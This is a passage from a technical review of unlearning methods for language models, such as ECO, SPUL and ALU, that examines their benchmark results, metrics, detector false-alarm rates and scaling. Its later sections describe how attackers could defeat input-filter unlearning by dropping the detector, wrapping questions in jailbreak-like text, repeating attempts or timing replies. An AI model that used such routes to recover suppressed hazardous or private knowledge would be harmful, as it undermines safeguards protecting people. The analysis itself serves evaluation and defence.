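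*Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces SPUL's most distinctive feature, the single prompt that precedes every query, with a small trained network that alters some of the vectors representing an image. The network acts only if a separate classifier decides that the image appears in the forget set, and other images reach the model unchanged. The method picks the vectors to alter from the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each word of the question draws on each part of the picture. It alters the parts with the lowest scores, which are often arbitrary patches of background. The reasoning is that noise spread over the whole image would distort what the model needs to answer sensibly, whereas a few unimportant patches can carry the signal to forget without much harm to the rest.

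## What the benchmark scores show

Bhaila and colleagues tested SPUL only on labels and multiple-choice letters. Liu and colleagues also tested ECO on written answers and long passages.

ECO corrupts the token embeddings of a flagged query by adding random noise, setting entries to zero or flipping signs. Liu and colleagues tune the corruption strength, $\sigma$, on sample queries until a chosen metric, such as accuracy, comes close to the value they expect from a retained model.

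### Questions about invented authors

For TOFU, Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and a smaller open model, Phi-1.5. They tuned the noise strength once, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 1% forget set, and reused that value for the 5% and 10% sets and for Phi-1.5.

They compared ECO with the four weight-based methods Maini and colleagues tested, versions of NPO, and a plain instruction that lists the authors' names and tells the model it knows nothing about them. Each cell below gives model utility, then forget quality, for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Higher is better for both.

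| Method | 1% (40 questions) | 5% (200 questions) | 10% (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.626 / 0.003 | 0.626 / 0.000 | 0.626 / 0.000 |
| Retained model | 0.613 / 1 | 0.603 / 1 | 0.610 / 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.602 / 0.007 | 0.000 / 0.012 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Ascent + retain training | 0.606 / 0.014 | 0.324 / 0.000 | 0.582 / 0.000 |
| Ascent + KL | 0.604 / 0.007 | 0.000 / 0.016 | 0.000 / 0.181 |
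| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.624 / 0.097 | 0.479 / 0.000 | 0.540 / 0.000 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.563 / 0.007 | 0.519 / 0.000 | 0.488 / 0.000 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.490 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.628 | 0.500 / 0.078 |
| ECO with noise | 0.626 / 0.919 | 0.626 / 0.965 | 0.623 / 0.581 |

On the smallest forget set, gradient ascent made the correct answers much less likely but barely changed forget quality, and on the larger sets it made the model unusable. NPO with retain training was the strongest alternative to ECO. Its forget quality stayed above the 0.05 threshold at all three sizes, but it lost between 13% and 22% of the original model's utility. ECO had higher forget quality and lost almost no utility. When Liu and colleagues zeroed entries of the embeddings instead of adding noise, ECO's forget quality was 0.965 on the 5% forget set and 0.967 on the 10% set.

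The benchmarks compare ECO with methods from 2024. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, examined twelve weight-based methods, most of which are missing from ECO's comparison. Some of the missing methods adapt NPO or RMU to make the forgotten knowledge harder to restore. ECO's lead over gradient ascent is weak evidence of how it would perform against the missing methods.

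ECO's utility score follows almost directly from its design. If the detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of unrelated queries (its false positive rate), and those queries are about as hard as the others, the score afterwards is

$$A_{\text{after}} = (1 - f)\,A_{\text{original}} + f\,A_{\text{corrupted}}$$

With $f = 0$, every unrelated query goes to the original model, so the corruption can't change the score. If the detector instead flagged 1% of the questions in an exam on which the model scores 58.9%, and the model could only guess at the flagged questions, the score would fall to 58.6%. Unchanged utility therefore mainly indicates a low false positive rate and doesn't measure how well the method forgets.

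In the 10% setting, ROUGE-L recall on the world-facts questions fell from 0.8917 to 0.8746 for ECO with noise, about the drop that losing two of the 117 answers would cause. Liu and colleagues report no false positives on those questions, so either the detector did flag a couple or something else in the run changed.

### How closely the answers resemble the retained model's

Liu and colleagues conclude from the forget quality scores that ECO closely approximates the retained model's outputs. Two other measures of the answers on the forget set, included in their full results, fit this conclusion less well. Each cell gives the length-corrected probability of the correct answer, then ROUGE-L recall, for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

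| Model | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9923 / 0.928 | 0.9887 / 0.957 | 0.9897 / 0.974 |
| Retained | 0.1788 / 0.383 | 0.1497 / 0.394 | 0.1476 / 0.395 |
| ECO with noise | 0.0001 / 0.054 | 0.0002 / 0.044 | 0.0003 / 0.078 |
| ECO with zeroing | 0.2642 / 0.518 | 0.1382 / 0.327 | 0.0998 / 0.307 |

At 1%, the noise variant has a forget quality of 0.9188, but it assigns the correct answers about 1/1,800 of the probability that the retained model does. Its answers also share far fewer words with the reference answers than the retained model's fluent guesses do.

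Forget quality misses this because it depends only on truth ratios. If the corruption multiplies the probabilities of the false and correct answers by the same small factor $c$, that factor cancels:

$$\frac{c \cdot P(\text{false})}{c \cdot P(\text{correct})} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

A model that assigns a probability of 0.12 to a false answer and 0.18 to the correct one has a ratio of 0.67. The ratio is the same if the probabilities are 0.00012 and 0.00018, although the model would then almost never write either answer. The ratio shows whether the correct answer is more probable than the false one, but not whether the model is still answering the question.

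Liu and colleagues' definition requires the ratio of the unlearned model's score to the retained model's to be near 1 on every metric. For the noise variant at 1%, the ratio is about 1.03 for the reported truth ratio, 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.0006 for answer probability. Zeroing comes much closer, with ratios for answer probability and ROUGE-L of 1.48 and 1.35 at 1%, 0.92 and 0.83 at 5%, and 0.68 and 0.78 at 10%. These scores roughly resemble a retained model's, so the claim to imitate one is much more plausible for zeroing. On Phi-1.5, the noise variant also comes closer at 5% and 10%, with a ROUGE-L of about 0.27 against the retained model's 0.40.

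The sample answers that Liu and colleagues print for Llama-2-7B-Chat are similarly uneven. When asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, the model running on corrupted embeddings answered "Rohan Miller", the kind of confident wrong guess that a retained model might make. When asked about another author's awards, it replied that it was "just an award giver", and for one question it returned nothing. A user who got these replies would probably suspect that something had interfered with the question.

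### Small samples and broken models

Forget quality also depends heavily on the number of questions. With $n$ questions for each model and a largest gap of $D$ between their distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reports a significant difference at the 5% level when roughly

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For example, in one side experiment, Liu and colleagues added noise to randomly chosen entries of the embeddings, at the same strength for all three sizes of forget set. The gap for each size can be calculated from the p-values.

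| Questions | Gap needed for significance | Forget quality | Gap implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 0.30 | 0.9188 | 0.125 |
| 200 | about 0.14 | 0.2705 | 0.10 |
| 400 | about 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.14 |

The gap hardly changes, but the score falls from an apparently near-perfect match to a clear failure. The main noise variant's score of 0.9188 on 40 questions also corresponds to a gap of 0.125, which on 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.004. The variant scores lower at 10% (0.5812) than at 1%, but the match is closer, with a gap of only about 0.055.

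This makes the 10% results the most informative in the main comparison, and both variants of ECO do well on them. The side experiments raise doubts about how easily others could reproduce those results. Liu and colleagues describe ECO as insensitive to the choice of corruption, but when they compared corruptions, all three noise variants scored below 0.01 at 10% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 0.58 for the noise in the main results. Flipping the sign of every entry failed even on 40 questions, scoring 0.0002, whereas flipping selected entries passed at every size. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues do recommend searching for the best corruption function and strength for each task.

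A model can also pass the test after it has stopped working. In the TOFU comparison above, gradient ascent with a KL loss has a forget quality of 0.181 at 10%, which is above the 0.05 threshold, but its utility is zero and its answers on the forget set have a ROUGE-L of 0.005.

*GUARD* (2025) presents a method that combines detection with restrictions on what the model generates, and compares it with weight-based methods on TOFU. Two of the weight-based methods reduced OPT-2.7B's utility to zero and left almost no overlap between its answers and the reference answers. Both had a forget quality of 0.1649, the same score that GUARD's method gets on Llama-2-7B.

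GUARD's score must come from the 1% task, because a test with 40 questions can produce that value and one with 200 or 400 can't. It corresponds to a gap of 0.25, twice the gap for ECO with noise, so ECO is well ahead on forget quality. GUARD is much closer to its target in wording, with a ROUGE-L of 0.391 on the forget set against 0.408 for its retained model, whereas ECO with noise scores 0.054 against 0.383. The figures come from separately trained models, so the exact margins mean little, but the ranking clearly depends on the metric. Like ECO, GUARD leaves model utility unchanged, at 0.6239.

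### Multiple-choice questions

The models are not fine-tuned before the WMDP and MMLU tests, since they can already answer questions on the material. Liu and colleagues tuned the noise on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions that GPT-4 wrote in the style of WMDP, to avoid exposing the real ones.

ECO was compared with prompting the model to answer wrongly and with four methods that change the model's weights. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random completions. SCRUB moves the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction. All scores are percentage accuracies.

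| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 58.9 | 64.2 | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 57.8 | 63.2 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| LLMU | 44.7 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 |
| SCRUB | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| SSD | 40.7 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| RMU | 57.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 47.1 |
| ECO with noise | 58.9 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 26.5 |

ECO scores close to the 25% target in every subject and leaves MMLU unchanged. RMU is the only other method that lowers the subject scores much without large losses elsewhere. Its high chemistry score probably reflects the model tested rather than a failure of the method. Liu and colleagues used a model that Li and colleagues had already trained and published, and Li and colleagues had concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. On those two subjects RMU scores within about five points of chance, and its MMLU score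 falls by 1.4 points.

ECO's scores near 25% are weaker evidence of what a model knows than the same scores would be for RMU. A model with RMU receives the whole question and still usually fails to pick the right answer, while ECO distorts the question so badly that the model has little usable information. Liu and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they investigated why several models with ECO scored exactly 35.8% on economics, well above chance. The corrupted questions had pushed these models towards answering D, which is correct for about 35% of the economics questions. A model that always answers D would get about that score however much economics it knows.

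The same behavior could explain a score below chance on the MMLU subsets. Each table cell gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the subject to forget, then its accuracy on the subject to retain.

| Method | Economics / econometrics | Law / jurisprudence | Physics / mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 / 47.4 | 45.0 / 74.1 | 41.8 / 34.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.5 / 43.0 | 41.1 / 66.7 | 41.6 / 33.0 |
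| RMU | 27.3 / 41.2 | 27.8 / 37.0 | 27.0 / 29.2 |
| ECO with noise | 20.6 / 47.4 | 24.5 / 74.1 | 23.1 / 34.6 |

ECO scored 20.6% on 628 economics questions, and bad luck is unlikely to explain such a low score over that many questions. Favoring an answer letter that is correct less often than the others would produce a score this low.

The scores on related subjects are the most impressive result. When RMU removed law, knowledge entanglement cut accuracy on jurisprudence by half. ECO instead depends on a detector to tell law questions from jurisprudence questions, which is an easier problem, though perhaps not quite as easy as the table suggests. In a separate count of errors, Liu and colleagues found that the law detector wrongly flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions. By the formula above, that should lower accuracy from 74.1% to about 70.5%, but the reported score is unchanged. They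 had rebuilt their detectors after other researchers found that the first ones relied on a line in each prompt that named the subject, so the accuracies may come from the earlier version. A score of 70.5% would still be far above RMU's 37.0%.

A model with low accuracy could still reveal the answer through its logits, for example if it always ranked the correct letter last. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct letter from a weighted sum of the model's output logits. They trained it on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half, for Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B-Chat and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Before unlearning, the probe recovered a substantial share of the answers from all three models, but with ECO it did no better than chance.

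This result rules out the simplest kind of leak through the logits, which some users can see. The same result would also be expected if the corruption had made the questions unreadable, since the model would then have no question to answer. The probe used only outputs for corrupted queries, so it couldn't detect knowledge in the weights.

Fan and colleagues later used WMDP to compare their twelve methods and argued that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well a model has unlearned, because it ignores what the model writes when it answers freely. They therefore added open questions to their evaluation. They did not test ECO or SPUL. With ECO, the answer to an open question would depend first on whether a detector trained on four-option questions recognised the subject without the options.

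### Copyrighted passages

The results below are for OLMo-7B and the copyrighted texts. Each cell gives the average similarity gap, where lower is better, followed by average accuracy on eleven general benchmarks. The "Mismatch" method trains the model on randomly combined text as well as on the retain set.

| Method | BBC News | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 / 53.3 | 74.7 / 52.6 |
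| Retained model | 0 / 59.2 | 0 / 59.2 |
| Ascent + KL | 6.5 / 48.9 | 1.0 / 47.4 |
| Mismatch | 3.9 / 53.5 | 8.2 / 50.4 |
| LLMU | 18.4 / 49.1 | 2.3 / 46.7 |
| ECO | 1.5 / 53.3 | 2.1 / 52.6 |

ECO comes closest to the retained model on the news articles. On the novel, gradient ascent with a KL loss comes closer than ECO but loses about five points of general accuracy.

The news result depends a good deal on the model. The main comparison uses OLMo-7B, whose gap of 1.5 is the smallest among the 19 models Liu and colleagues tested on this task. The median is 2.5, so the 1.5 is better than typical, but not by much. Llama-2-7B has the largest gap, at 11.3 in the full results. Elsewhere, the paper gives ECO's gap on BBC News as 11.8 without naming the model. The other figures beside it match Llama-2-7B, so the 11.8 and the 1.5 almost certainly describe different models.

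Most of Llama-2-7B's gap comes from BERTScore, which is 44.3 with ECO and 75.1 for the retained model. Two unrelated English passages would normally score higher than 44.3, so some of the outputs were probably empty or garbled. Gradient ascent with a KL loss had a gap of only 2.7 on this model. ECO had or tied for the smallest gap on nine of the 19 models. Various other methods had the smallest gap on the other ten, often with a loss of general accuracy, and none was as consistent as ECO. The KL method's gap, for example, ranged from 0.5 to 17.9.

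ECO preserves general accuracy less well when measured against the retained model. OLMo-7B scored 59.2% before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the news articles and 53.3% afterwards. ECO also scores 53.3%, because it sends unflagged queries to the fine-tuned model, so its ratio to the retained model is about 0.90. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 the ratio is 0.84. ECO doesn't lower accuracy further here, but it can't undo the loss that came with the unwanted training. Fan and colleagues similarly found that the preliminary fine-tuning for TOFU and for MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, substantially lowered a model's ability to follow instructions, and they chose WMDP partly to avoid this.

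The perplexity scores raise a more serious doubt about what the similarity gap measures. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity with a model they had fine-tuned on the copyrighted text. ECO's output on the Harry Potter task has a perplexity of 1.2, so this model gave each next token a typical probability of about 83%. Output from the original model, which reproduces the book almost word for word, has a perplexity of 1.1. Simple repetition can't explain why ECO's output is so predictable, because 51% of its tokens are distinct, compared with 63% for the original model and 18% for the retained model.

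One possible explanation is that the corrupted prompt makes the model reproduce a different passage of the same book. The similarity gap would not detect this, because it compares the output only with the passage that the user asked for. Alternatively, the output may be new text that is predictable to another model with similar training because it consists of the first model's most likely tokens. Searching the whole book for long matches with ECO's output would distinguish between these explanations.

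## Scaling to larger models and to many targets

An unlearning method may have to scale to larger models, more examples to forget, or more separate targets. More examples don't always mean more targets. A forget set of 1,000 reviews that mention one actor has a single target, while deletion requests from 1,000 customers create 1,000 targets, perhaps with only a few examples each. There is much more evidence about how ECO and SPUL scale with model size than with the number of targets.

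### One noise setting for 100 models

Liu and colleagues ran ECO on WMDP with 100 models. Seventy-eight were general models, ranging in size from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion weights, to DeepSeek-V2-Chat, with 236 billion. The other 22 had extra training in biology, chemistry or code. The team tuned the corruption strength only on Zephyr-7B and used the same value for all the other models.

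The averages for the 78 general models are below, in per cent. The last column is accuracy on eleven general benchmarks.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 64.3 | 46.3 | 42.4 | 61.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 55.5 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| ECO | 25.0 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 61.3 |

With ECO, a model's score after unlearning hardly depends on its score before. Biology scores ranged from 43.1% to 80.0% before unlearning and from 22.8% to 27.2% after it. Simply instructing models to answer wrongly gave far less consistent results. It cut Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 65.6% to 24.0%, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct only from 80.0% to 77.6%. ECO was also effective on Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B despite that model's extra biomedical training, lowering its score from 79.2% to 23.7%.

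The experiment tests the corruption on 100 models but tests the detector only once, because the detector reads only the query and so makes the same decisions whichever model follows it.

Even the corruption results are not very independent of one another. OLMo-7B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat all scored exactly 24.7% in biology, 23.5% in chemistry and 26.6% in cybersecurity. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat and StableBeluga2 all scored 24.1%, 26.5% and 24.6%. Models guessing independently would almost never agree to a tenth of a point in three subjects. Most likely, the models in each group answered every question with the same letter, as several models did in economics, in which case their scores would depend only on the answer key.

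This probably explains why one noise setting works so widely. Any noise strong enough to make a multiple-choice question unreadable gives a score of about 25%, so the score doesn't show when the noise is stronger than necessary. Excess noise is easier to detect in written answers. On TOFU, Phi-1.5 used the noise strength tuned for Llama-2-7B-Chat and passed the forget-quality test at every forget-set size. But on the 5% and 10% forget sets, it gave the correct answers a probability of only 0.03 to 0.04, compared with about 0.13 for its retained model.

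The comparison with weight-based methods also leaves out the largest models. The largest model tested with RMU was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which has 47 billion weights. On that model, RMU reduced biology accuracy to 32.0% and lowered the MMLU score by 1.6 points, while ECO reduced biology accuracy to 25.0% without lowering the MMLU score. For the two models above 100 billion weights in the main comparison, the only alternative to ECO tested was the instruction. All 100 models date from 2024 or earlier, before models that write out long chains of reasoning became common.

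### What "no additional cost" covers

Liu and colleagues say that ECO's overhead does not grow with model size. This is true of the detector. Running it before Llama-2-7B added between 4 and 10 milliseconds to a WMDP question, and about 21 milliseconds to a passage that took nearly three seconds to generate. A larger model would be slower, so the same delay would be a smaller share of the total time. A TOFU question about a forgotten author, by contrast, took roughly twice as long with ECO, 164 milliseconds instead of 79, because ECO ran a second classifier to find the names in the query.

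The claim holds for the corruption strength only as long as one value transfers. If the owner has to retune it, each step of the search compares the model's outputs at a slightly higher and a slightly lower strength. With 100 sample questions, that is 200 runs of the model per step, and each run takes more compute on a larger model. The search still takes much less compute than fine-tuning because it needs no gradients. Checking that the chosen value works takes further runs. The longest experiments on models with over 100 billion weights typically took two to five days.

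SPUL has no equivalent setting that transfers between models. Its trained vectors must be as long as the model's token embeddings, which have 2,048 numbers in OPT-1.3B, 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B and 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B. Each model needs its own prompt, trained with gradients from that model. Bhaila and colleagues trained prompts for all three on SST-2, using the same loss weights and 30 vectors each time. The table cells give retain accuracy, then forget accuracy, in per cent.

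| Model | Before unlearning | With SPUL |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 99.47 / 99.16 | 94.87 / 16.84 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 99.89 / 99.72 | 95.70 / 14.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 99.48 / 99.30 | 98.87 / 5.97 |

They conclude that larger models adapt better to the task, and the largest model does seem better at telling the two sets apart. The F1 scores imply that OPT-1.3B gave no label to about 4% of the retain reviews, while LLaMA-2-13B gave no label to roughly 0.1%.

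Still, three models from two families, with one run each, are weak evidence of a trend. Some of the difference in retention could come from tuning, since LLaMA-2-7B reached 99.15% on the retain set with a smaller weight on the KL loss. The difference in forgetting is harder to explain by tuning, because LLaMA-2-7B still scored 12.98% on the forget set with that setting. Going from 13 billion weights to 236 billion is also a large extrapolation.

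### More examples to forget

Bhaila and colleagues also trained SPUL on a quarter, a half and all of the SST-2 forget set. They tested each prompt on the same 610 unseen reviews that mention the chosen people.

| Forget reviews used | Retain accuracy | Accuracy on those forget reviews | Accuracy on unseen forget reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (about 356) | 99.37 | 26.69 | 39.84 |
| 50% (about 712) | 97.66 | 18.96 | 23.61 |
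| 100% (1,425) | 95.70 | 14.88 | 17.38 |

Using more data improved forgetting and helped it generalise. With a quarter of the reviews, accuracy was 13 points higher on unseen reviews than on those used in training, but with all of them the gap was only 2.5 points. Bhaila and colleagues suggest that a larger forget set gives the forgetting objective more weight in training. A small sample may also contain too few reviews of some of the people for the prompt to learn their names. However, using more data also lowered retain accuracy by 3.67 points, or about 1,700 of the 46,331 retain reviews.

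So size alone isn't a problem for SPUL, at least when the examples to forget have something obvious in common. Bhaila and colleagues also cite Yelp, with over 5,000 reviews to forget, as evidence that SPUL is robust to size, but Yelp is where SPUL forgot least. The SST-2 results are more worrying for small requests. If someone asks a company to delete a dozen reviews, SPUL has very little to train on, and raising the weight of the forgetting loss wouldn't supply the missing examples.

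ECO needs fewer real examples because a language model can write more. For the MMLU subjects, Liu and colleagues started with 10 to 15 forget questions and generated others in the same style. However, a forget set can be large overall and still have too few examples of one target. When Liu and colleagues trained a WMDP detector on 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and only two chemistry questions, it missed about 27% of the hazardous questions.

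### False alarms from many detectors

Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the three MMLU subjects and explain that a single one was infeasible. The test removes one subject at a time and keeps all the others, so the model should forget a physics question when physics is the target and retain it when economics is. One yes-or-no detector can't classify the question correctly in both cases. A model owner who wanted to remove all three subjects together wouldn't have this problem. A single WMDP detector covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a single TOFU detector covers up to 20 authors.

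Separate detectors are still attractive when requests arrive one at a time. The owner can add a detector for a new target without touching the old ones, and can delete it if the request turns out to be mistaken. The difficulty is that false alarms add up. If each of $k$ detectors wrongly flags a share $f$ of unrelated queries, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

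$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

| Number of detectors | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

With 100 detectors, each with a 0.1% false-positive rate, ECO would corrupt nearly one unrelated query in ten. If Zephyr-7B had to guess on those questions, its MMLU score would fall from 58.9% to about 55.7%. This drop of about 3.2 points is more than twice the drop RMU caused by changing the weights.

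Real detectors probably aren't independent. If all 100 made mistakes on the same queries, the total would stay at 0.1%, and if none of their mistakes overlapped, it would be 10%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. Detectors fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share some mistakes, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many.

It is also hard to show that a detector is good enough. To keep the total share of unrelated queries flagged near 1% with 1,000 independent detectors, each one could flag only about one in 100,000. The TOFU detectors flagged none of 41,297 general benchmark questions, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be up to about 0.007% at 95% confidence. A thousand detectors at that rate would together flag about 7% of unrelated queries.

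The threshold, the score above which a detector flags a query, matters a lot for the MMLU detectors. Based on their published rates, and again assuming independence, the three together would flag about 0.4% of queries on general benchmarks at the default threshold, and about 17% at the threshold that Liu and colleagues calibrated on separate data. DeepSeek-V2-Chat's general accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 65.1%, so they probably used the default threshold when they measured it. Some of that loss is intended, since the general benchmarks include the removed subjects.

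Running many detectors takes computing power as well. Some of ECO's detectors are fine-tuned versions of a model with a billion weights, so 100 of them would have 100 billion weights in total, compared with seven billion in the model they protect. An engineer could avoid most of this computation by sharing one network between all the detectors and giving each target its own small output layer.

### Retraining one detector

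The owner could instead use a single detector and retrain it whenever a request comes in. This detector has only one false positive rate, but that rate may well rise as the list of unlearning targets grows and more innocent queries resemble something on it. A list of 1,000 real people, for example, will include some who share a name with someone else. TOFU uses invented authors, so results on it give little idea of how often a detector would confuse real people.

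Retraining the detector for a new target has to include the old targets too. Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train only on new material, and if the detector stopped recognising an old target, the original model's full answer would come back. The owner therefore has to test every target again after each update and keep examples of everything people have asked to have forgotten, which is a problem when they asked for privacy reasons.

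*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes removal as a cycle of seven stages that ends with verification and maintenance. It also notes that current systems can hold the same information in document stores, caches and the memory of AI agents. Retraining the detector does not delete the information from any of these places, and, according to the survey, researchers have paid less attention to coordinating removal across them.

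A mixed list of targets causes a further problem for ECO. The best type and strength of corruption can differ between tasks, but a binary detector can't indicate which setting a query needs. The detector would have to identify the target, or at least whether the query concerns a person, a novel or a hazardous subject.

The ECO experiments don't test unlearning requests that arrive in sequence. For TOFU, Liu and colleagues trained new detectors for 2, 10 and 20 authors instead of updating one as the list grew. The results show that a detector can handle 20 invented authors, but not whether a detector updated after each request would still handle the first author after the twentieth request.

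### Combining soft prompts

One frozen model can serve different tasks with different prompts. Bhaila and colleagues don't test whether two prompts can work together on the same query, and there are good reasons to doubt that they can.

Suppose an owner trains one prompt to forget reviews of actor A and another to forget reviews of actor B, then puts both in front of every query. Each prompt's retain set includes the other actor's reviews, so training rewarded each prompt for preserving the correct labels that the other should suppress. In a model such as LLaMA-2, the second prompt's activations also depend on the first, which was absent during training. The image classifiers of Hendrix and colleagues worked with several prompts at once, but only because training had mixed the prompts at random.

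Length is also a problem. A hundred prompts of 30 vectors each would take up 3,000 of the 4,096 positions LLaMA-2 can process, leaving about 1,100 for the query and the answer.

A safer option is to train one new prompt on all the targets together. On SST-2 this takes nearly three hours of GPU time, so handling 100 requests one by one would take about 12 days. Processing them in batches would reduce the GPU time but leave each target exposed for longer. The owner could instead keep a separate prompt for each target and use a classifier to choose between them. That would avoid the conflict between prompts, but SPUL would then depend on a detector, as ECO does.

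### Keeping a list of names

Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, avoid both trained prompts and trained detectors. Their system, ALU, keeps a list of names and filters the model's answers through four "agents", which are language models with different instructions:

1. The first agent answers the query with no restrictions.
2. The second looks for direct or indirect references to anyone on the list, and writes five cleaned-up versions of the answer for each target it finds.
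3. The third, GPT-4o, scores each version from 1 to 5 for how well it removes the target and how useful it still is.
4. The fourth combines the best versions into a final answer, or refuses if their average score is too low.

To add a target, the owner adds a name. Requests can arrive in any order, and nothing needs retraining.

Checking the answer also catches cases that ECO's detector would miss because it checks only the question. In one example, a user asks how Viktor Krum, a Harry Potter character, found the Yule Ball. The question doesn't mention Hermione Granger, who is on the list, but the natural answer does, so ALU rewrites the answer without her. False alarms should also do less harm, because ALU edits the answer, while ECO would scramble the whole query.

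Sanyal and Mandal report that ALU still works with up to 1,000 targets, with an effectively constant running time. They also tested it with Qwen-2.5 14B on 100 real historical figures. On questions about those people, the ROUGE overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 1.000 to 0.000 with ALU. On questions it was meant to keep answering, the overlap was 0.986. A single-model filter scored 0.115 and 0.553 on the two sets of questions, respectively. ALU's result is strong for suppression, but zero overlap is not evidence of output-space unlearning, since the retained models for TOFU scored around 0.4.

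The constant running time is plausible, because a thousand names add only a few thousand tokens to a prompt. But the running time is long even for one target. If each cleaned-up version and each score takes one model call, a query that touches one target needs 12 calls, whereas ECO adds a few milliseconds. ALU also relies on capable agents. On prompts in other languages, its privacy score was 9.5 with GPT-4o and 6.0 with a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

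The WMDP table is a poor guide to how ALU compares with other methods, because some of its figures probably belong to a different model and some to different methods. It compares ALU with five weight-based methods but not with ECO. ALU scores 26.31% in biology and loses 1.3 points on MMLU. Sanyal and Mandal label the model as Llama-3 8B, but all four of the original model's scores are within 0.4 points of those that Liu and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B, and its 64.57% in biology is well below the 72.9% they measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The SCRUB row also nearly matches Liu and colleagues' row for LLMU, and the SSD row nearly matches their row for SCRUB.

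## Whether matching a retained model's outputs counts as unlearning

ECO and SPUL leave everything the model learned in its weights. The case for calling the result unlearning anyway depends on who is using the model:

1. Users meet the model only through its outputs.
2. On every relevant query, those outputs match a retained model's.
3. So for those users, the model has unlearned.

The conclusion follows only if unlearning means just a change in what users see. It would be false for an engineer who can switch off the detector.

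### What users can see

The first premise is easy to defend for a commercial model that runs on its owner's servers. A customer sends text and gets text back, perhaps with logits, but can't inspect the weights. If the outputs always matched a retained model's, she couldn't tell from them that the forgotten material was still in the weights.

The premise fails for anyone who holds the weights, as Liu and colleagues concede. That includes people who download an open model, the owner's staff, a partner company that hosts a copy, and a thief. Running the same weights without the detector takes no special skill and immediately restores the original answers.

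One reply is that changing the weights often doesn't stop such people either. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attackers recovered supposedly removed information through jailbreaks or a little fine-tuning. Still, fine-tuning takes data, computing power and some expertise, whereas an attacker can defeat ECO by leaving out a component, so ECO offers no protection for a model with public weights.

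Even an ordinary customer can measure how long the system takes to answer. On TOFU, ECO's second classifier, which finds names, roughly doubled the time for a question about a forgotten author, whereas a question about a retained one took only about 3 milliseconds longer. Network delays would blur the difference, but someone who repeated each question many times could probably work out which authors the detector flagged, however convincing the answers were. The owner could prevent this by running the second classifier on every query, but this would slow every query down.

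### Every relevant query

ECO's best evidence for the second premise comes from TOFU. The detectors flagged every forget question. With zeroing, the model's answers on the two larger forget sets came fairly close to the retained model's in probability, wording and forget quality.

But matching outputs on every query is a demanding standard, because the original model answers in full whenever the detector misses one. Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't capture these misses because it compares averages. If the detector missed one hazardous biology question in a hundred, Zephyr-7B's accuracy with ECO would rise only from 24.7% to about 25.1%, still almost exactly the target.

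A few misses matter little for ordinary users, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through. Liu and colleagues' first TOFU detector missed 7.52% of questions surrounded by jailbreak-like text, and a version with extra training missed 1.75%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once 54% of the time with the first detector and 16% with the second. These figures are rough because attempts to get the same fact are unlikely to be independent.

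It is also unclear which queries are relevant. Suppose that the obscure novelist in the forget set once won a prize. A retained model asked who won it would probably name somebody else. The question doesn't mention her, so a detector trained on questions about her might well let it through, and the original model would give her name. SPUL puts its prompt in front of this question too, but the prompt has little effect on queries that don't resemble the forget examples. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), co-written by ECO's first author, lists a precise definition of the unlearning scope among the things that earlier research overlooked, and calls for adversarial tests of whether unlearning worked.

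Someone who counts matching outputs as unlearning can retreat to a weaker claim that is much easier to support, that the model behaves almost as though it had unlearned when people ask ordinary questions in ordinary ways. This fits the limits Liu and colleagues set for ECO. They assume that even attackers send prompts similar to those the detector learned from, and they say that ECO doesn't address a motivated adversary who tries to compromise the detector.

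### A refusal, an empty reply and "unknown"

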